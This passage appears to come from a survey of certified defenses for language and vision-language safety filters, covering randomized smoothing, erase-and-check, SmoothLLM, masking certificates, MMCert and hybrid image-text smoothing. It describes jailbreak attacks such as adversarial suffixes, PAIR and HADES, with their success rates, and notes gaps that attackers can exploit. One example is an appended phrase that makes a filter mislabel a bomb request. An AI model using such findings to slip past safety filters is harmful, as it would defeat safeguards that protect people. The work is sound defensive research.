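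$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

If a is 0.30, b is 0.25 and ρ is 0.7, then γ is 0.998, so even a similarity of 0.9 would be far too low. The required similarity is lower when the possible answers are far apart, and the results differ accordingly. At a distance of 0.5, the protected CLIP encoder had a certified correct label for 72.6% of the ImageNet pictures, which came from only 50 classes. When it had to find the right caption among many similar ones, the best certified figure at that distance was 9.3%, compared with 56.1% accuracy without an attack.

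Xia and colleagues also cite work by Nirala and colleagues that uses incremental smoothing and caching to reduce the computation that ordinary smoothing needs for CLIP-type classifiers. Caching is useful because users can give CLIP a new list of labels at any time. The vectors for the noisy images don't depend on the labels, so a system can store them and compare them with the new list without running the image encoder again.

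Medical models need more adaptation because smoothing works only if the model stays accurate on noisy scans. In *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) adapt existing models without fully retraining them. One version of their method learns adjustments to the image and text inputs from a few labeled examples. The other needs no examples and adapts the image side during use, by training a small add-on to give more confident predictions on noisy inputs. They report much higher certified accuracy than earlier methods for several models and types of medical image.

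The smoothing proof requires the same base model for the original and altered images, so adapting the model during use can invalidate it. The proof still applies if the model adapts to each noisy copy separately, because the adaptation is then part of the base model. It fails if the system adapts once to the uploaded image and then collects all the votes, because an attacker who alters the image also alters the model.

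These certificates apply to labels, such as the name of an object or a diagnosis. They are useful when the label is the final output, but they do not show that a chatbot will refuse a harmful request.

### From similar features to a refusal

A refusal depends on the language model as well as the encoder. To prove a refusal from Xia and colleagues' bound, one would have to show that the language model refuses for every vector within the guaranteed similarity. A similarity of 0.5 allows the vector to turn by up to 60 degrees, and there is no simple rule like the caption comparison for what the language model does in that range. If the original vector were as close to the boundary between refusing and complying as it is to the boundary between the two captions in the example, even a guaranteed similarity of 0.99 would not be enough to prove a refusal.

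The certified experiments protect one vector that summarizes the whole image, but a language model usually receives many visual tokens. An attack could change the summary vector only slightly while greatly changing a few of those tokens, for instance where it hides an instruction in the image. A proof for the language model's input would have to cover all the tokens.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may not cover open-ended answers. They describe certifying the whole model as appealing but difficult and computationally demanding, and present encoder certification as a practical compromise. Encoder certification limits how much an attack can distort the encoder's representation of the image, but not the probability of a harmful answer.

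### CeTAD and the toxicity of answers

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CeTAD*, certify the step from the image encoder's vectors to the model's text answer, which Xia and colleagues leave out. They do this by adding noise to the vectors and examining the answer.

They first collect several harmful answers to the request and measure how far the model's answer is from each of them. For one harmful answer r_h, the distance of a new answer r is

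$$D(r, r_h) = 1 - \big(\lambda\, T(r) + (1-\lambda)\, C(r, r_h)\big).$$

T(r) is a toxicity score between 0 and 1 from a text classifier, C is the cosine similarity between the two answers, and λ sets their relative weights. Cosine similarity alone can be misleading. Yin and colleagues compare a statement that women are equal to men with one that women are inferior. The two statements have a similarity of 0.967 because they share most of their words, but their toxicity scores are 0.005 and 0.997. With λ = 0.5, the distance from the second statement is 0.51 for the first and almost zero for the second itself.

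The certificate uses the same bound as ordinary smoothing. P is the share of noisy vectors for which the average distance from the harmful answers exceeds a chosen threshold, and δ is the largest permitted change to the vectors. With P = 0.99 and δ equal to σ, at least 91% of the noisy vectors would still produce answers beyond the threshold. The certificate therefore limits how often an answer resembles the known harmful ones or sounds toxic. Yin and colleagues intend the framework for existing vision-language models and illustrate the distance with MiniGPT-4, which is built on the language model Vicuna-13B.

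Toxicity is an imperfect substitute for harm. Clear and polite instructions for a crime could have a toxicity score of only 0.01. Even if their similarity to a known harmful answer were 0.95, their distance from it at λ = 0.5 would be 0.52, slightly more than that of the harmless statement about equality. A threshold that accepted the harmless statement would also accept the instructions. The measure suits insults and hateful claims better than requests for dangerous knowledge.

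The limit δ also applies to the encoder's vectors, not to pixels. Yin and colleagues chose this because some attacks write text into a picture or change its composition, and pixel distances describe such changes poorly. One can check a particular altered picture by running the encoder and measuring whether the vectors stay within δ of the originals. But the certificate does not specify which pixel changes would keep them there, and it does not cover a nearly invisible change that moves the vectors farther than δ.

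One could in principle combine the two methods by using Xia and colleagues' bound to limit how far the vectors move, but this would require a lot of noise. A guaranteed similarity of 0.75 allows a vector of length 1 to move by up to 0.71. To cover that distance with 10,000 unanimous votes, Yin and colleagues' method would need to add noise with σ = 0.22 to each number in the vector. If the vector has 768 numbers, the noise would be about six times as long as the vector itself, and little information about the picture would reach the language model.

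### Defenses that work without a proof

Some methods reduce the success of much larger attacks but provide no guarantee at that size. Xia and colleagues tested their smoothed encoder in LLaVA-1.5 against attacks with a limit of 16/255, giving the attacker full access to the encoder and the added networks. The strongest attack, FOA, was designed to make the model name a particular wrong object. The smoothed encoder reduced the attack's success rate from 81.0% to 0.2% and raised the model's accuracy under attack from 3.8% to 87.2%. With a limit of 32/255, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time even with the smoothed encoder.

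This version averages only eight noisy copies and adds about 0.36 seconds per image. The certificate applies to an encoder that takes the exact average over all possible noise, which eight copies only approximate. The tests covered captions, object names and multiple-choice questions but no harmful requests, so they can't show whether the smoothed model would keep refusing such requests.

Hossain and Imteaj did test harmful requests. They trained the CLIP encoder to produce similar vectors for original and altered images. Feature smoothing has the same aim, but their method provides no bound. Their encoder reduced the success rate of ImgJP from 28% to 15% on the larger LLaVA model and from 34% to 19% on the smaller one. They credit part of the improvement to obscuring the gradients that attackers use to choose their changes, which calls for caution because attackers may find other ways to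 choose them.

Another option is to clean the image with a diffusion model before passing it to the vision-language model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* found that, at suitable settings, the difference between the cleaned image and the original resembled Gaussian noise, especially for attacks with limits of 32/255 and 64/255. The vision-language model must then behave safely on noisy images, which a large p_A also requires. Training models to refuse reliably under noise could therefore improve both this defense and the certificates.

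Both kinds of defense rely on the altered picture having an original. Hossain and Imteaj also tested HADES, an attack that builds a harmful picture from written instructions and generated images, then refines it. For requests about violence, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on the larger LLaVA model and 96% on the smaller one. Their encoder reduced these rates only to 64% and 72%.

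## What has been certified when an attacker alters the text?

Researchers have certified safety filters against altered text, but not the answers that a chatbot writes. The strongest guarantees cover text that an attacker adds to a harmful request, up to a fixed length. If the attacker may replace any of the request's own words, the guarantee covers changes to about two tokens. The methods delete, hide or replace tokens, whereas image certification methods add Gaussian noise.

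Much of this work began as a response to adversarial suffixes, often meaningless strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. The usual test set is AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests that average about 16 tokens.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced a method called erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, the system runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

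Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends six tokens to it. With d = 10, one of the ten shortened versions lacks exactly those six tokens, so it is P itself. The filter flags it, whatever the six tokens were. For any suffix S of at most d tokens, therefore,

$$\Pr[\text{system flags } P + S] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P].$$

The right-hand side, averaged over a set of harmful requests, is the filter's ordinary detection rate. A developer can therefore certify the system by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without generating any attacks. The certified rate is the same for every d.

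Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", detected 92% of the AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained on 400 of the requests, detected all of the remaining 120. These detection rates are also the certified rates under attack. For comparison, a 20-token suffix can lower GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

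A filter with a true detection rate of 97.5% could still score perfectly on 120 requests, and that score applies only to requests like those in AdvBench. If the filter misses a request in its plain form, erase-and-check guarantees nothing about the attacked version.

The method certifies longer suffixes than a majority vote would, because one flagged version is enough to label the whole prompt harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the same shortened prompts could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. They don't need a majority because they certify only against attacks that make a harmful prompt look harmless, and users have little reason to attempt the reverse.

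### The cost in time and false alarms

Each shortened version the filter checks can produce another false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would raise the rate to about 2%. A harmless request may also look harmful when cut short. For example, "How do I get rid of a body of water in my garden?" can become "How do I get rid of a body". Kumar and colleagues therefore told Llama 2 to treat incomplete requests as harmless, and they included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

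The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives results for DistilBERT, where n is the prompt length.

| Added tokens | Versions to check | Largest d tested | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | d | 30 | 98% | Under 0.3 s |
| One block anywhere | About nd | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered anywhere | Grows as n^d | 6 | 99.2% | 28 s |

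Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower when the block could be anywhere. Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12 because its speed and accuracy had both dropped.

These figures probably understate the computation needed for real prompts. The harmless test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so for most of them the system ran out of tokens to erase long before it reached 30. For scattered tokens and d = 6, a 14-token prompt has about 6,500 versions to check, while a 100-token prompt has 1.27 billion. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and examples such as "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" are a poor test of how often the system flags harmless requests that sound risky.

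A faster variant checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected over 90% of prompts attacked with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.03 seconds each. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the version with exactly the attacker's suffix removed.

### SmoothLLM's formula and its assumption

Erase-and-check protects the main model by filtering its input. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SmoothLLM, a defense that works on the model's answers instead. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q percent of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels the answers, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. The method works because adversarial suffixes are fragile. In the paper's tests, randomly replacing 10% of a suffix's characters cut its success rate to below 1%.

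Let s be the probability that the model answers one altered copy safely. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N answers are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} s^t (1-s)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% if s is 0.8, but only 37% if s is 0.4.

Ordinary smoothing estimates the corresponding probability from votes on the input being certified, and the proof then covers every alteration within a stated distance. Robey and colleagues instead calculate s by assuming that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Under this assumption, s is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

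The result depends heavily on k. In the paper's tests on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, s is 0.78 and the formula gives a success probability of 99.0% for ten copies. If k is 12, s is 0.09 and the probability is below 0.1%.

The formula covers only suffixes that break after k changes. The defender doesn't know k, and the attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes. The formula therefore isn't a certificate in the usual sense, which would cover every suffix up to a given length.

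SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One variant avoids this loss by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt when the vote favors safety. The formula doesn't apply to that answer, since it was not part of the vote.

### Allowing for attacks that survive

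No suffix has to be k-unstable, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then changed more and more characters of the attack. The success rate fell quickly at first but leveled off above zero. For suffix attacks on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, it followed

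$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013,$$

where i is the number of changed characters. According to this curve, about 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters change.

Their revision calls a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. This gives

$$s \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change}].$$

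In the worked example, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 10% of the 240. The chance of changing at least six suffix characters is 97.8%, so s is at least 0.929. Ten copies then give a success probability of 99.998%.

That figure is too optimistic if ε is an average over many attacks, which is how Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, in which case voting works very well. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes succeed on almost every copy. Voting cannot stop those suffixes, so the defense would fail against about 5% of attacks, however many copies it used.

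The values also change with the attack. PAIR, which uses a language model to rephrase a request persuasively, survives more character changes than a meaningless suffix because its effect depends on meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra advise developers to refit the curve for each model and attack. The revised formula describes known attacks more accurately than the original, but it doesn't cover unmeasured attacks.

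### Stronger attacks on existing defenses

Chen and colleagues showed how much a defense's measured success can depend on the attack. They tested four deterministic defenses on three models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One defense blocks prompts with improbable wording, and another reminds the model to behave safely. Against attackers who did not know about the defense, each of the four kept Llama-3-8B refusing at least 82% of the time. The strongest attack, by an attacker with full access, reduced the refusal rate to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defense, and to 2% in the other.

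Defenses that alter the prompt at random appeared to do much better, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues consider these figures misleading, because randomness makes it hard for the attack to find successful suffixes that may well exist. Their own masking-based filter labels a question about making a bomb "safe" when the words "do not answer this question" follow it. SmoothLLM's refusal rates were 62% to 68%, so at least 32% of attacks succeeded. In tests by its creators, under 1% did. The tests differ in several ways, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole gap.

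### A bound for random masking

For defenses of this kind, Chen and colleagues derive a certificate that assumes nothing about the attack except how many tokens it replaces. In the simplest version, the system independently masks each token of the prompt with probability β and runs a safety filter on the result. The clean smoothed probability p_A is the share of these masked copies that the filter flags.

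Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. The masked copies of the original prompt then fall into two groups.

- In a share β^d of the copies, the mask hides all d positions. The attacked prompt produces exactly the same copies with the same probabilities.
- In the remaining share, 1 − β^d, at least one of the original tokens is still visible. The attacked prompt can't produce any of these copies.

In the worst case, the filter flags every copy in the second group, and the attack eliminates all of those flags. Whatever remains of p_A must come from the first group, which the attack doesn't affect. The flagged share after the attack is therefore at least

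$$p_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

If β is 0.1 and the attacker replaces two tokens, 1 − β^d is 0.99, so a filter that flags 99.5% of the masked copies before the attack is guaranteed to flag at least 0.5% afterward.

For other kinds of random change, Chen and colleagues restate the worst case as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked one. The worst filter corresponds to filling a knapsack of capacity p_A with the least possible value, which is done by adding the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. For Gaussian noise, this is the Neyman–Pearson construction and gives the usual certified radius for images.

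They call the rule for changing tokens a kernel. Besides masking, they study a uniform kernel, which replaces each token with a random different one with probability β. Only the d altered positions affect the calculation. Let i be the number of those positions where a noisy copy differs from the original prompt, and j the number where it differs from the attacked prompt. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the ratio of value to weight is

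$$\left(\frac{r}{1-\beta}\right)^{j-i}, \qquad r = \frac{\beta}{|V|-1}.$$

All copies with the same i and j have the same ratio, so the system can treat them as one group. For two altered tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this reduces about 2.5 billion combinations to six groups.

Given the same p_A, random replacement certifies at least as many tokens as masking at the noise levels used here. The advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows and is already rare at 50,257 tokens. In practice, p_A differs between the two because only masking shows the system which words are missing.

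### How many tokens the certificates cover

Chen and colleagues built their filters by prompting language models to classify each request as "safe" or "unsafe". Before classification, they ran the damaged text through a diffusion language model to restore it, much as a denoiser does for images. They certified 50 AdvBench requests with β = 0.1, a million noisy copies per request and 99% confidence. The table gives the average text budget for each filter, in tokens for the first two rows and in characters for the last, which uses the same kind of random changes as SmoothLLM.

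| Kind of noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Random tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Random characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

Even with GPT-4o as the filter, the guarantee covers only about two replaced tokens.

These results depend on which model restores the masked text. When GPT-4o restored it for the Llama-3-8B filter, the average budget rose from 1.82 to 2.76. The budget was zero when Vicuna or Llama-3-8B did the restoring, because these models often repeated their instructions or returned nothing useful. Self-denoised smoothing, a 2023 method in which a language model repairs its own noisy input, may have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues describe that method as a defense against minor changes in sentiment analysis, a much easier task than recognizing disguised harm.

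Chen and colleagues report larger budgets for a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The system adds 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request and applies the noise only to tokens after the tenth. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B filter had an average budget of 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. These budgets count replaced tokens in the noisy region, so they don't guarantee protection against every appended string of six tokens. They also apply only if the attacker leaves the first ten tokens unchanged, and those tokens make up more than half of the average AdvBench request.

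More noise increases the budget in this setting, up to 12.35 tokens for masking at β = 0.5 and infinity at β = 1. An infinite budget is easy to achieve because at β = 1 the system ignores everything after the tenth token, so it would also miss a harmful request that began with ten harmless tokens.

### Why the threshold has to be tiny

All these certificates use the very low decision threshold mentioned earlier, τ = 0.000046. Masking could not certify this many tokens at an ordinary threshold. Since p_A is at most 1, the guaranteed share after an attack is at most β^d, and a certificate requires

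$$\beta^d > \tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d < \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln \beta}.$$

The right-hand side is 4.3 for β = 0.1 and 7.2 for β = 0.25, so masking can certify at most 4 and 7 replaced tokens, respectively, whatever model does the filtering. The average of 6.57 in the suffix setting is already close to the limit of 7, so a better filter could add very little.

The filter must be almost perfect to reach the limit. With β = 0.1, certifying one replaced token requires the filter to flag just over 90% of the masked copies of the original request. Certifying two tokens requires 99%, three requires 99.9%, and four requires 99.995%.

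Chen and colleagues recalculated their results for higher thresholds, averaging over the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o filters with β = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Masking | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The budget is zero at τ = 0.1 because a single replaced token can reduce the guaranteed share to 0.1 or less. A majority vote, with τ = 0.5, could certify a budget of one token only if β were above 0.5. The filter would then have to recognize harmful requests with more than half of their tokens missing, on average. Heavier noise raises the theoretical limit, but in the experiments it hid too much of the request. When the attacker could replace any token, the Llama-3-8B filter's average budget under masking fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5.

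### Calibration and false alarms

Chen and colleagues set τ through the calibration described earlier, using ordinary chatbot tasks from a set called MT-Bench. For a prompt with no flagged copies among 100,000, the 99% upper limit on the true flagging rate is

$$1 - 0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046,$$

and they used this limit as the threshold. The value thus reflects how many copies they could afford to test, and says nothing about how much evidence of harm would justify a refusal.

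They observed no false alarms in calibration, but they used no separate test prompts, so this does not establish that the rate is zero in ordinary use. The 99% confidence applies only to each prompt separately. To reduce false alarms, they instructed the filter to label unclear requests "safe". The calibration did not target harmless questions about weapons, drugs or security, which the filter may be more likely to flag than ordinary chatbot tasks.

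Using such a low threshold in a real service would also take a lot of computation. The proof guarantees that an attacked prompt's flagging rate stays above 0.000046, but at that rate the service would need to check 100,000 noisy copies of every incoming prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy. If one flagged copy were enough to block a prompt, a harmless prompt with a true rate of 0.00001, well below the threshold, would be blocked 63% of the time. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take even more copies. The certification experiments alone took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors.

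### When a larger budget is a mistake

A few edits can make a harmful request harmless. Changing "hack" to "log" in a request for instructions to hack into a corporate network turns it into an ordinary question about logging in. A filter certified against any one-token change to the original request would have to flag the harmless version too.

Chen and colleagues use this observation to define the Human Bound. K is the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before the request stops being harmful. A filter that always judged the meaning correctly would change its decision after those K edits, so its text budget could be at most K − 1. They estimated K themselves for each of the 50 requests, without independent annotators. The average bound was 2.12 tokens.

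By this estimate, the GPT-4o filter's budget of 2.02 tokens is therefore close to the most that a correct filter could have. When GPT-4o restores the masked text, the budget is 2.76, which is above that maximum. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the harmful words are gone. The certificate then probably covers some harmless prompts, which the filter is certain to flag.

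Erase-and-check can make the same mistake. If a moderator pastes in a harmful message and adds "Is this a threat?", the system erases the question, checks the message alone and flags the prompt. The guarantee requires this result whenever the filter flags the message alone and the added question is no longer than d tokens.

Noise imposes a second limit, the Bayesian Bound. With probability β^K, the noise removes all K critical tokens, and a correct filter then has nothing to flag. So p_A is at most 1 − β^K. Putting this into the masking formula gives a guaranteed share of at most β^d − β^K, which is positive only if d is smaller than K.

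To see how the limits change with length, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times in one prompt, so that an attacker would have to alter every copy. The table gives average budgets in tokens for the Llama-3-8B filter with β = 0.25. The Bayesian Bound applies to random replacement, so it can exceed masking's limit of 7.

| Copies of the request | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound | Certified, random tokens | Certified, masking |
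|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 6.84 |

With five copies, a correct filter could in principle withstand more than 14 replaced tokens, but the certificates cover only about 7. Most of this gap comes from adding the same noise to every token, so better filters would not close it. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the noise with each word's importance, though nobody has a practical proof for that yet. They also propose using the filter's behavior on several reference prompts, since their bound is already the best possible from p_A alone.

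The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much an attack changes a request. A harmless request can be one or two replacements away from a harmful one, while a rewording that asks for the same harmful thing may differ in every token. The masking and replacement certificates don't cover insertions or deletions, and inserting a single word at the start shifts every later token. Erase-and-check covers insertions but not replacements.

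Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are less effective against long, natural-looking attacks. One such attack resembles many-shot jailbreaking but uses only five examples. Under this attack, Vicuna refused 66% of the requests without a defense. It refused only 30% when the defense masked and restored the prompt, and 16% when the defense replaced tokens at random.

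## Can one certificate cover image and text altered together?

Researchers have certified a safety filter against an attacker who alters the image and the text at once. In the main experiment, the guarantee covers, on average, about three appended tokens combined with an image change of about 3 in ℓ2 distance. These averages exclude inputs for which no text budget could be certified, and they depend on a very low decision threshold.

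### Harm that appears only in combination

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) points out that the phrase "love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless but make a hateful meme when combined. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a dataset of such cases. For many of its hateful memes, the dataset includes a "benign confounder", the same meme with the smallest change to the image or the text that makes it harmless. A filter that looks at only the image or only the text does poorly on this dataset.

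Ordinary requests can be dangerous in the same way. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, where asking to stand behind the railing is safe but asking to stand beyond it is not. They also gave three vision-language models 60 pairs of images that differed in one small region, such as a traffic light turning red. The models judged both images correctly in only 15 to 28 of the pairs. In 78 cases a model called the unsafe image safe, and in 61 of these it correctly answered a question about the changed detail. The models usually detected the hazard but didn't connect it with the request.

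A certificate for such a pair can't allow many changes to the text, since a single word may decide whether the pair is harmful.

### Why separate certificates do not combine

A certificate for only the image or only the text applies only when the other input stays fixed, so neither kind covers an attack that changes both.

Suppose a filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of a harmful image-text pair and decides by majority vote. Each copy has every text token masked with probability 0.75 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to the image.

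- If the attacker changes one token, the 25% of copies in which that token is visible may all lose their flags. At least 65% of the copies are still flagged.
- If the attacker moves the image by a distance of σ, at least 61% are still flagged.
- If the attacker does both, the flagged share can drop to 41%. The text change leaves flags on 65 of the 75 percentage points in which the token is hidden, or 87% of those copies. The image change can then reduce this 87% to 54%, and 54% of 75% is 41%.

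Each separate certificate is valid, but some filters with these vote shares would still fail against the combined attack.

Delattre and colleagues use a counterexample to explain the problem. In it, adding noise to the text has only two possible outcomes, a and b. The attack makes b much more likely but barely changes the probability of a. For example, b might rise from 1% to 10%, a ratio of 10, while a falls from 99% to 90%, a ratio of 0.91.

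As in ordinary smoothing, the worst possible filter flags the noisy copies with the lowest ratio of likelihood under the attacked input to likelihood under the original. The noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, so the ratio for a pair is the text ratio times the image ratio, and the filter flags every pair whose ratio is below a single threshold. Text b has a higher ratio than text a, so the image ratio must be lower for a pair containing b to be flagged. If the attack moves the image by σ, the image cutoff for b is 2.4σ farther from the attacked image than the cutoff for a.

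Two separate analyses would set one limit for the text ratio and another for the image ratio, with the same image cutoff for a and b. No such pair of limits describes the worst filter, so the analyses miss the most damaging case.

### MMCert and random subsampling

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMCert*, which they describe as the first certified defense for multimodal models. MMCert treats each input as a collection of basic elements, such as pixels, video frames or pieces of audio. It randomly keeps k₁ elements of the first input and k₂ of the second, then runs the model on them. After repeating this many times, it outputs the label the model predicted most often.

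The perturbation set has a separate limit for each input. The attacker may add, delete or modify up to r₁ elements of the first and r₂ of the second, and may change each of them by any amount. The proof depends on how often a random sample avoids every altered element. For modifications, this share is

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i},$$

where n_i is the number of elements in input i. The attack can't affect the samples that avoid the altered elements. In the worst case, all the other samples switch from the winning label to the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the certificate therefore requires

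$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q),$$

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on recognizing emotions in video clips with sound. MMCert kept 5 of each clip's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker modifies eight frames of each kind, q is 0.61, so the winning label needs a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert certified the correct emotion for more than 40% of the clips.

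An older method that pools all the frames before sampling certified none. It kept about 3.8% of both kinds of frame, whereas MMCert can keep a much smaller share of the audio frames and still have a large sample of 1,000. The pooled method needed a lead of 92 points to certify anything, but both methods used only 100 samples, and even a unanimous vote of 100 can't establish a lead above about 87 points at 99.9% confidence. MMCert certified nothing for the same reason when the attacker could modify ten frames of each kind, which requires a lead of 93 points. More samples might have produced certificates in both cases.

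Subsampling works when evidence is spread over many frames, but it does badly on memes, where the harm may depend on one word and one part of the picture. Delattre and colleagues tried an MMCert-style method on about 100 memes that their filter flagged when it saw the whole input. When the method kept half of the text tokens and half of the image patches, the filter flagged only 12% of the samples on average. Keeping the whole image but only a fifth of the text produced no certificates either.

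They report that none of the memes passed the certification threshold. That threshold must have been higher than the 0.000046 they use for their own method, because the average couldn't be 12% if every meme were below that value. But a lower threshold probably wouldn't have helped much. If the method keeps half of the tokens, a changed token appears in half of the samples, so the filter must flag more than 50% of samples to survive even one change. If it keeps 5%, the filter must flag more than 5%, but the average was 1.8%.

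### Hybrid randomized smoothing

Delattre and colleagues instead add noise to both inputs, using a method called hybrid randomized smoothing. It has probability β of replacing each eligible text token with a random one, and it adds Gaussian noise to the image. It then runs the filter on many noisy pairs to compute a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the filter flags a noisy pair as unsafe.

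The next step is to find the worst filter with that p_A. Let γ(z) be the likelihood ratio of a noisy text z, meaning its probability under the attacked prompt x₁′ divided by its probability under the original prompt x₁. If the attack moves the image by ε, the worst filter flags images up to a cutoff that depends on the text:

$$c_z = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}.$$

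The cutoff is measured in standard deviations of the noise, starting from the original image and moving toward the altered one. The single threshold t has to make the filter's total flagged share on the original input equal to p_A:

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x_1)\,\Phi(c_z) = p_A.$$

Exactly one value of t does this, because the left side rises smoothly with t. With noisy text alone, many outcomes have the same ratio, so the total jumps as t increases and may skip over p_A. The image noise removes these jumps. A computer can then find t by repeatedly halving an interval, and the share still flagged after the attack is at least

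$$p_{\text{adv}} = \sum_z p(z \mid x_1')\,\Phi\!\left(c_z - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

This bound covers one attacked prompt, but the certificate must hold for every permitted attack. With random replacement, the bound depends only on how many tokens the attacker changed, so one calculation covers every attack with d changed tokens. On the image side, Delattre and colleagues prove that the bound never rises as the altered image gets farther from the original, so checking the largest permitted distance is enough. The image radius for a given d is the largest ε at which p_adv stays above the decision threshold τ.

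If the noise masks tokens instead of replacing them, the formulas reduce to

$$p_{\text{adv}} = \beta^d\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-(1-\beta^d)}{\beta^d}\right) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

This calculation gave the 41% in the earlier example. It reduces to the ordinary image bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ε/σ), when d = 0, and to the masking bound for text, p_A − (1 − β^d), when ε = 0. The general formulas also reduce to the image-only and text-only certificates. If the text is unaltered, every γ(z) is 1 and all the cutoffs are equal. If the image change is negligible compared with σ, only the text ratios matter, and the problem becomes the knapsack problem used for text alone.

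### Tests on hateful memes

The filter in the experiments was LLaVA-Guard. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *LlavaGuard* as a family of vision-language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that judge images against a written safety policy. Delattre and colleagues gave it a fixed policy, instructing it to consider the text, the image and their combined meaning, and to answer "Safe" if the intent was ambiguous.

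They built their test set from the Hateful Memes data. They discarded memes whose text alone was flagged by the filter, used an image editor to erase the writing from the remaining pictures, and checked that the filter classified each picture as safe. They then kept the 400 memes that the filter flagged when it was given the picture and text together.

The attacker could alter the image and append up to d tokens to the text, such as the meaningless string in Delattre and colleagues' slides. The method represents a prompt as a fixed number of positions, with padding tokens after the text, so appending a token counts as replacing a padding token. The noise affects only the positions after the original text. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the smoothed filter flagged 94% of the unattacked memes, compared with 34% when the noise could replace any word.

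The table gives the average certificates for 100 memes.

| Certificate | Image radius | Text budget (appended tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

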